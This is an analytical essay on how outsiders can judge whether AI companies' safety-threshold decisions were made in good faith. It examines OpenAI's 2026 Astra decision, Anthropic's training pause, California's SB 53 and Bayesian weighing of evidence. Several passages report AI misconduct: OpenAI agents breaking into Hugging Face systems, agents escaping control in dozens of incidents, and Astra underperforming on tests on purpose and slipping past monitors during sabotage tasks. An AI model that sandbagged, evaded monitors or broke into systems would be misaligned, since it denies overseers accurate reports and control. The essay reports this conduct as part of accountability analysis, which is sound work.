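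Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to announce that a model has crossed a threshold and delay its release. Let *C* be the cost in lost sales, extra safeguards and ground lost to competitors. Let *G* be what the company gains from the announcement, such as trust and publicity, and let *S* be the value that an honest company places on avoiding the danger. A company that cares only about its commercial interests will delay if *G* is greater than *C*, while an honest one will delay if *G* + *S* is greater than *C*. The delay distinguishes between them only if

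*G* < *C* < *G* + *S*.

Suppose a delay costs a company $300 million and earns it $100 million in goodwill. If an honest company values the extra safety at $400 million, only the honest company will delay. But if the government is threatening strict new rules, and a delay would help the company avoid another $250 million in costs, the gain is $350 million even for a company that places no value on the extra safety. Both kinds of company will then delay, so outsiders can't use the delay to tell them apart.

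People engaged in motivated reasoning don't do this sum, but they too have little reason to resist an answer that costs the company nothing.

A sacrifice is evidence of good faith only to the extent that the company gave up something it would otherwise have kept. If a company attributes a four-week delay to a threshold but already needed three weeks to repair its security, the threshold added only one week. A company whose models are all harmless never has to make such sacrifices, so their absence is a bad sign only if the company has had close calls.

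### OpenAI's decision on Astra

By August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist thought this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved its security.

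Astra was a different model, which OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of cybersecurity risk. It had concluded this the night before, using expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. A model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turning them into working attacks without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

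OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but continued other work on the model. The company also began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. It still planned to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

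On 18 August, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring increased the computing power used by the monitored work by roughly 20%, and the company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Ten days later, it restarted the large training run.

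On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built one attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

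OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company accepted that its restrictions would also block some legitimate work by people defending computer systems. OpenAI also monitored all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which had a "significant compute cost" according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

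### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

The Preparedness Framework in force was the April 2025 version, which OpenAI linked to in its September announcement. It required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The original version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a different rule.

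| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws counts as Critical if the model can do it in | All software projects | Many well-protected critical systems |
| OpenAI may continue developing a Critical model if | Safeguards reduce the remaining risk to High or below | It has specified Critical-standard safeguards, and they "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
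| OpenAI may release a Critical model if | Safeguards reduce the remaining risk to Medium or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The 2025 version tightened the Critical threshold by making it easier to reach, but it made the conditions for release less definite. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to test Astra with its safeguards on and show that it was no worse than Medium. An example of Medium was a model that more than halved the time attackers needed for key tasks.

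It is unclear whether Astra would have passed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards might stop the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. The 2023 version also allowed OpenAI to reduce the risk by limiting access to trusted users, as it did with Astra's most advanced features.

The August pause satisfied the 2025 rule only on a generous interpretation. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra while it was still working out which controls a Critical model needed. It could argue that the duty to halt applied only once it had determined that Astra was at the Critical level, and that it had described its safeguards by the time it made that determination on 1 September. But on that interpretation, a company can keep developing a model as long as its test results remain inconclusive.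 The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the company added those in August.

The release is easier to defend. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model if its leadership judges the safeguards sufficient, and the company announced that they were. However, the 2025 version had left the Critical standard blank, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it appears to have released Astra without doing so. It therefore chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient with no published standard for outsiders to check its judgment against. OpenAI described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, more than two months after Astra became available.

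OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in its monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks. The framework requires the case for a Critical model's safeguards to hold up against any such ability that OpenAI discovers. OpenAI's main answer was that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. That may be a good answer, but it relies on the model behaving well, and the monitors are meant to catch misbehavior.

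On the other hand, OpenAI did not try to use the framework's escape clause. That clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. A company looking for an easy way to release Astra might at least have mentioned the clause.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

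OpenAI may have judged Astra honestly and accepted the cost. The 7 August announcement is better evidence of this than the 1 September one, because the results in August were still inconclusive and OpenAI could have asked for more research before announcing or pausing anything. By September it had working attacks on well-protected software, which would have been hard to explain away even for someone who wanted to.

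The Hugging Face breach and government attention gave OpenAI other reasons to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, in the same week as the first Astra announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release and briefed selected companies on it that week. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, recounts that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several AI companies.

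The breach accounts for some of the most expensive measures. On 18 August, OpenAI presented the two-week training pause as part of its response to both the breach and the Astra results. On 1 September, it specified that the pause had followed the breach, so outsiders should not count those two weeks as a cost of the threshold determination. The determination's costs were the extra monitoring of Astra, the stricter controls on Astra workloads, the limits on customers' access, and any part of the delay that the breach would not have caused anyway.

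The announcement was also good publicity, since a warning that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems advertised its abilities. Five days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). But publicity can't easily explain the whole decision, because OpenAI could have gotten it without paying for so much monitoring or restricting the features that made the model famous.

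All of these motives may have played a part, which weakens the decision as evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is honest, in the sense that it would accept an unwelcome answer. Suppose also that an honest company would have made this decision 80% of the time. If a biased company would have made it only 10% of the time, the decision should raise the outsider's estimate to about 89%. But if a recent breach and political pressure would have led a biased company to make it 50% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 62%.

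Internal records could help an employee or board member tell the explanations apart.

| Evidence | If the determination mattered most | If the breach and government attention mattered most | If publicity mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release plans from before 6 August | An earlier release date | A delay for security work already planned | A release already planned for early September |
| Work that stopped only because of the Astra results | A lot | Little | Little |
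| Response to a similar result in a quieter period | A similar slowdown | A much smaller one | An announcement with few expensive measures |

Outsiders may eventually get some of this evidence. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and the rules provide for discussions with employees. The pilot would reveal more about the Astra decision if the assessors could also read the Safety Advisory Group's records from August.

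On the public evidence, the breach probably explains much of the slowdown in training, while the determination explains the additional restrictions on Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for those restrictions and for announcing an inconclusive result within a day, but not for all of its setbacks that summer.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models until it has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Separately, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week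 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Amodei presented the training delay as voluntary and wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it. If so, the delay shows that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it reveals little about how the company interprets ambiguous test results. OpenAI's August decision is more relevant to that issue because it followed directly from test results.

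*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor that doesn't slow down, the delay gives up nearly half of its lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may be better evidence of good faith than the pause, since they will continue to slow model development after public attention has faded.

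The cost of the release pause is harder to estimate. Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so it might not have planned another major release for some time. The pause will cost Anthropic sales only if it lasts past the date the next model would have been ready.

Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. One morning's rise doesn't prove that the pause was profitable. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have been relieved to read that no incident was behind the delay. But if they had thought the pause would seriously damage the company, the price would probably have fallen. In the inequality, *G* may have been greater than *C*.

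The timing also makes the decision harder to interpret. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares had started trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. A decision to delay made before the offering, when bad news could have reduced the amount raised, would be stronger evidence of good faith than one made afterwards.

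Anthropic was also under pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some of its own staff feared that its strongest internal models were unsafe to release. A company that cared only about its reputation and retaining its researchers might have paused too.

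Critics have also accused Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September. A leading company may well benefit from rules that slow everyone down, but commercial advantage is a poor explanation for delaying its own training, because that gives competitors time to catch up.

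Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision. One of Anthropic's latest proposals suggests a limit to what it will give up. Amodei wants AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. The shorter wait fits its argument that a company acting alone can't slow down as much as a whole industry, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a much longer delay while its competitors carried on.

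Anthropic's actions in January should be more informative. If it records the security and alignment standards it wants to meet before restarting training, then waits until it meets them, even if that takes until March, outsiders will have much better evidence of good faith. If it restarts on schedule without explaining what has improved, they will struggle to tell whether the delay served safety or the company's image.

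### What one costly decision says about others

A costly decision is good evidence that a company would accept a similar cost again, but weak evidence that it would accept a much larger one. Suppose 40% of companies would accept any unwelcome answer, 40% would accept one only if they could afford the safeguards, and 20% would accept one only under outside pressure. A company then accepts an unwelcome answer that delays a release by a month. Suppose every company in the first two groups would have done the same, and a quarter of those in the third. The decision raises the chance that the company would accept another affordable answer without outside pressure from 80% to about 94%, but raises the chance that it would accept a ruinous one only from 40% to about 47%.

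A cybersecurity test can produce a working attack, which leaves much less room for motivated reasoning than the ambiguous evidence on biological weapons and automated research. So a company that was honest about Astra might still interpret a staff survey or a laboratory trial in its own favour.

OpenAI also decided within four weeks that it had adequate safeguards for Astra. Its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement uses the same words to require a halt, but a halt there could stop the research that keeps the company competitive, and adequate safeguards might take far longer to build. The Astra decision is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI's self-improvement judgments are sound. Anthropic's record is another reason for caution, because the company applied ASL-3 as a precaution when those safeguards were ready but was less careful about its next biological threshold.

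Still, a decision in one area is some evidence about the others. The same executives usually approve all of a company's determinations, and people who have announced one unwelcome result may find it easier to announce the next. The monitoring and security that OpenAI built for Astra should also make it cheaper to protect other dangerous models, which would reduce the temptation to declare them safe.

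A company could exploit this by being strict where it costs little, then citing that record when it makes a convenient judgment on a more expensive threshold. Board members can guard against this by ranking thresholds by how much the company would lose if a model crossed each one, and examining the determinations on the most expensive ones most closely.

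## Combining the signs into a verdict

Courts often have to decide whether someone acted in good faith, and like anyone assessing a threshold determination, they can't directly observe what the person believed. Many legal tests therefore depend on whether the person honestly believed what they said and whether it was reasonable to believe it in the circumstances. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses both criteria, and assessors of threshold determinations can do the same.

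### How the law tests good faith

SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage the risks. It also forbids large developers to make such a statement about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

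To qualify for the exception, a statement has to be both reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who privately thinks a model has crossed a threshold but announces that it hasn't is not acting in good faith, even if the published evidence looks decent. Another executive may sincerely believe the same announcement, but only because the evaluators retested every worrying result and none of the reassuring ones. That belief might be honest but unreasonable. The exception can therefore exclude motivated reasoning as well as strategic misreporting.

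A US securities rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 230.175* resembles SB 53 in that it stops protecting a company's forecast if someone shows that the forecast lacked either a reasonable basis or good faith. A US statute published by GovInfo is more forgiving, because a person who sues over a forecast can lose if they fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. People engaged in motivated reasoning would usually escape liability under that test, since they believe what they say.

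The two questions are also useful outside court. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the staff it had surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the automated-research threshold. The claim may well have been sincere, but it is harder to call it reasonable, because one of the 16 people surveyed had never directly said that the model didn't meet the threshold.

Lawmakers added the good-faith exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The section on false statements does not specify who has to prove good faith, and that burden could decide a close case.

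SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the good-faith exception does not cover this duty. A company can therefore break the law if it fails to follow its own framework because of a sincere misunderstanding.

Other provisions create evidence that outsiders can use. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must explain any material change to its framework within 30 days of making it. If it removes sensitive information from these documents, it must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the missing passages would have changed a reader's conclusions. But the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation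 objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

### The Midas Project's complaint

A dispute about OpenAI shows why breaking a commitment and judging in bad faith are different accusations. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. It describes three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It names harmful manipulation as a fourth category but leaves the tiers for that category to further research.

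In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to its major releases since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the same models under its Preparedness Framework.

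The wording of the newer framework partly supports each side. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to reviewing the tiers in each category before it accepts the remaining risk from a model. It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model, but SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results of any assessment it carries out under the framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers internally, it probably should have disclosed them in some form. If it didn't assign them, it should be able to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impracticable.

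The omission makes little difference for cyberattacks. The highest tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. The omission matters more for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess it. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI had found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors detecting it, so readers had good reason to want to know which tier OpenAI thought Astra was in.

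Neither a court nor the attorney general appears to have ruled on the missing tiers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attorney general did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The opening of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has tested these allegations yet.

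The Midas Project's complaint is about adherence, meaning whether OpenAI did what its framework requires. Even if the Midas Project is right about the law, the omission of the tiers is only weak evidence of how OpenAI reached its conclusions about Astra. An honest company might leave out the tiers because its staff thought the older framework was enough, or because two teams each expected the other to add them, while a dishonest one might fill in every tier with a convenient number.

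An earlier complaint from the same group bore more directly on motive. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards that the Midas Project believed the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to OpenAI, the model needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

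OpenAI released the clarification with the model that benefited from it, which looks like possible soft defection. The best evidence against that would be a document, written before anyone had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI already interpreted the rule this way.

### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule offers a way to combine several signs. For each one, an outsider estimates how often it would appear if the company's judgment were motivated, and how often if the judgment were in good faith. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 points towards motivated reasoning, a ratio below 1 points towards good faith, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all. The outsider then multiplies the ratios by the odds they started with:

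posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose a company announces that a model is below its automated-research threshold, and an outsider starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the judgment was motivated. The outsider then learns that the company changed its criterion after seeing the results and kept no record of dissent. But earlier in the year, the company had declared that another model had crossed its cybersecurity threshold, at considerable cost. The percentages in the table are invented.

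| Sign | How often if motivated | How often if in good faith | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion changed after the results | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| No dissent record | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Costly declaration | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

Multiplying the starting odds by the ratios for the three facts gives 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.125. The outsider converts odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, and 1.125/2.125 is about 53%. This is close to the 50% they started with because the three facts nearly cancel out.

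Leaving out a sign can greatly change the answer, even when everything said is true. A critic who mentioned only the changed criterion and the missing dissent record would get 82%, while a company spokesperson who mentioned only the costly declaration would get 20%.

Nobody has measured how often these signs appear in motivated and honest judgments, so the outsider should also try other figures. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

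| Change to the example | Probability that the judgment was motivated |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| The company had documented the flaw in its old criterion before testing, so the ratio is 1 | 27% |
| Honest companies lack dissent records just as often, so the ratio is 1 | 43% |
| The costly declaration reveals less about a different threshold, so the ratio is 0.5 | 69% |
| The outsider starts at 20% instead of 50% | 22% |
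| The outsider starts at 80% | 82% |

If several figures are uncertain at once, the range is even wider. With ratios between 2 and 5 for the changed criterion, 1 and 2 for the missing dissent record, and 0.1 and 0.5 for the costly declaration, the answer could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, so reporting "53%" as a finding claims much more precision than the estimates allow.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In this example, a dated memo explaining why the company changed its criterion could reduce the probability from 53% to 27%. Learning that few companies keep dissent records would reduce it only to 43%, so a board member with time for one request should ask for the memo.

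### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios works only if each sign adds new information. Suppose the outsider notices that the cut-off has moved since the previous determination and counts this inconsistency as another sign with a ratio of 3. The odds rise to 3.375, and the probability from 53% to 77%. But the inconsistency is the same changed criterion, which the outsider has already counted. Any company that changes its criterion will look inconsistent with its last release, whatever its motives, so the second ratio should be 1.

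In general, the outsider should estimate the second ratio only among companies that already show the first sign. Suppose evaluators also repeated the worrying tests but not the reassuring ones. Among companies that changed a criterion late, this might happen at perhaps 60% of those with motivated judgments and 50% of the honest ones. The ratio is then 1.2, even if it would have been 3 had the outsider known nothing else about the company. The probability that the judgment was motivated rises from 53% to about 57%.

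Double counting can also make a company look better than it should. Suppose it delays a release, moves staff to safety work and publishes an essay about its sacrifice. If the outsider gives each of these a ratio of 0.25, the probability of motivated reasoning falls from 53% to about 2%. But all three may result from one decision by the chief executive, so counting them separately could overstate the evidence of good faith.

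It helps to note the decision, meeting or person behind each sign. Signs with the same cause should share one ratio, perhaps slightly further from 1 than the ratio for any of them alone. This would reduce many long lists of accusations or good deeds to two or three separate pieces of evidence each.

### What scorecards measure

Several organisations already publish scores for AI companies' safety policies. The most detailed scores are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study of twelve developers by the research group SaferAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each developer's framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons for all 780 scores.

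Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

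Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm promises. They found that most of the frameworks used discretionary language for important actions such as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. SB 53 may make the problem worse, because a company legally required to follow its framework has a reason to write a vague one.

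The scores are much less informative about any particular decision. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force both when the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6 with the help of a flawed staff survey. The policy's score is 34% in both cases, although Anthropic treated the uncertainty very differently. The score compares a document with an ideal that no company comes close to meeting, so 34% does not mean there is a 66% chance of bad faith.

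Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have better procedures than it publishes, or may ignore the ones it does publish. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card despite committing to share its evaluation results. They checked only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it set that threshold far too high.

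A footnote in the study contains better evidence about a decision than the scores do. An early draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those draft thresholds. The company published the final framework the following month without them. An outsider would still need to know when and why xAI decided to remove the thresholds, but a sequence like this should have a likelihood ratio well above 1.

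Scorecards also disagree because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers a company's wider safety work, scored Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%. An outsider might use either score to adjust their starting odds slightly, but shouldn't multiply it in again after examining the company's criteria and decision rights directly, because the score already reflects them.

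### Companies that learn to show the right signs

If outsiders reward companies for showing signs of good faith, companies with something to hide will start showing them too. Suppose 40% of companies that judge honestly keep a dissent record, compared with 10% of those that don't judge honestly. Finding a record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the chance of motivated reasoning from 50% to 20%. After a few years of praise for such records, the figures might rise to 80% and 60%. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.75, and finding a record would lower the chance from 50% to only 43%.

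This is partly good news, since more companies would write down objections, and even a company that keeps records for show may find it harder to ignore what they contain. But outsiders should gradually give less credit for any sign that has become easy to produce, and more weight to things a company can't easily arrange by itself, such as a test plan that an independent body has held since before the tests, or a delay that cost much more than it earned in goodwill.

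Unpredictable checks can also help. A company can prepare one model's file for inspection, but if a reviewer chose a file at random from the past two years, the company would have to stage all of them, which is much harder.

### Candid companies and their critics

Critics knew about the flaws in Anthropic's February survey largely because Anthropic had disclosed them. Judging companies on the flaws they disclose could therefore penalize the honest ones and discourage the others from disclosing theirs.

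The solution is to consider how the flaw became public as well as how serious it is. Suppose a flaw occurs in 60% of motivated determinations and 30% of honest ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of motivated reasoning. Suppose also that honest companies disclose the flaw 80% of the time and motivated ones only 20% of the time.

| What the outsider learns | How often if motivated | How often if in good faith | Ratio |
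|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the flaw | 60% × 20% = 12% | 30% × 80% = 24% | 0.5 |
| The company had the flaw and hid it | 60% × 80% = 48% | 30% × 20% = 6% | 8 |

On these figures, a flaw is evidence of good faith if the company disclosed it, but strong evidence against good faith if an employee or investigator had to reveal it. Disclosing a flaw does not fix it, so the survey was still poor evidence about Opus 4.6, whatever the disclosure suggests about Anthropic's honesty.

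The lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar issue. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures use the same definition of an incident, the undisclosed incidents should count against OpenAI much more than the disclosed ones. If the larger figure includes many trivial cases, the gap is weaker evidence against OpenAI.

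Legal liability could also discourage candour. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk in case someone called their statements misleading. SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It also helps expose hidden flaws. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report a large developer to the authorities for making misleading statements about its framework or for not following it.

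### Hindsight

People who know that something went wrong tend to think it was obvious beforehand. California's complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the weeks before it, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether staff ignored the signs or missed them matters greatly when judging good faith, because staff who read a warning and carried on should explain why, while staff who never saw it may only have had bad monitoring.

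A bad outcome can still be evidence. If careless companies have a serious breach in 10% of years and careful ones in 5%, a breach has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of carelessness. Treating every earlier choice as suspicious because of the breach counts the same evidence twice.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by working from the file as it stood on the day of the decision and writing down their ratios before they learn the outcome. Auditors follow a similar principle when they review past accounting estimates.

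### Critics with motives of their own

Outsiders can want a particular answer as much as any company does, and all the biases that affect evaluators can affect them too. A campaigner may need a scandal, a competitor may want an advantage, and a researcher who has predicted bad faith for years may want to be proved right.

The website *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI on an agreement it made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit business. About six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The site acknowledges this met the requirement, but "just barely", and suggests the appointment was a PR move amid the uproar over OpenAI's safety.

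The site may be right about the motive, and meeting a legal requirement is weak evidence of good faith. But the site would surely have criticised OpenAI more harshly for missing the deadline, and meeting a deadline and missing it can't both be evidence of bias. If biased companies are more likely than honest ones to make an appointment on time, they are less likely to miss the deadline, so missing it would count in OpenAI's favour. A critic who rejects that conclusion should treat the appointment as neutral or as slight evidence of good faith.

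Anyone can apply this check to their own reasoning by asking, before they look at the evidence, what each possible finding would show. They can also swap the names and ask whether they would judge a company they admire the same way. Listing the weaknesses in their own case should help too, as it did for Babcock and Loewenstein's bargainers.

Critics should disclose their interests as well. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, a company that came third in their study, so readers can allow for that. Interests can also favour the companies. The credits of Ziosi's report on SB 53 show that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

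Even unbiased critics will make false accusations if most determinations are honest. Suppose 20 out of 100 determinations are motivated, and a careful outsider correctly identifies 70% of them but also wrongly suspects 15% of the honest ones. The outsider will make 14 correct accusations and 12 false ones, so 46% of the accusations will be wrong.

### Verdicts the evidence can support

Outsiders should judge three questions separately: whether the company followed its framework, whether its evidence supported its conclusion, and whether its reasoning was motivated. They can often settle one of the first two from public documents. METR could find that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research without accusing anyone of bias, and the Midas Project could be right about the missing tiers even if everyone at OpenAI acted honestly.

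Motive is harder to judge, so the verdict needs to be graded. How sure an outsider should be depends on what they intend to do. An unnecessary outside review does little harm, so a 10% chance of motivated reasoning may be enough reason to ask for one. A false public accusation can do a lot of harm, so an outsider might wait until they are 90% sure before accusing anyone. The cut-offs in the table are a reasonable compromise, though others might choose differently.

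| Verdict | When to give it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith likely | The chance of motivated reasoning stays below 20% on every plausible set of ratios, and at least one sign would have been expensive to fake | Accept the company's account of its reasoning, but keep checking the evidence |
| Unresolved | The answer falls between 20% and 80%, or depends on which ratios the outsider chooses | Ask for the missing records or an outside review |
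| Motivated reasoning likely | The chance stays above 80% on every plausible set, with at least two signs that have separate causes, after the company has had a chance to reply | Say so publicly, and have someone without a stake redo the determination |

The worked example leaves the verdict unresolved. Its 53% would technically meet the usual standard in civil courts, which is "more likely than not", but it rests on three invented ratios, and those are not enough to decide a case against someone.

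Public evidence will also leave most real determinations unresolved. Anthropic's judgment on Opus 4.6 is one example. Its one-sided follow-up suggests motivated reasoning, but its openness about the original answers and its cooperation with METR suggest good faith. OpenAI's decision on Astra comes closer to "good faith likely", but a biased company might have done much the same because of the Hugging Face breach and political pressure. The missing risk tiers hardly affect either verdict.

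No combination of the six signs can establish strategic misreporting. A changed criterion or an empty dissent record is about as likely when people have fooled themselves as when they are lying, so it does little to distinguish the two. An accuser needs evidence of what the decision-makers believed, such as a message in which an executive accepts that a model has crossed the threshold a week before announcing that it hasn't. Outsiders will rarely see such a message unless an employee or a court reveals it. The attorney general's office has subpoena powers, but it complains that OpenAI has mostly sent it public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

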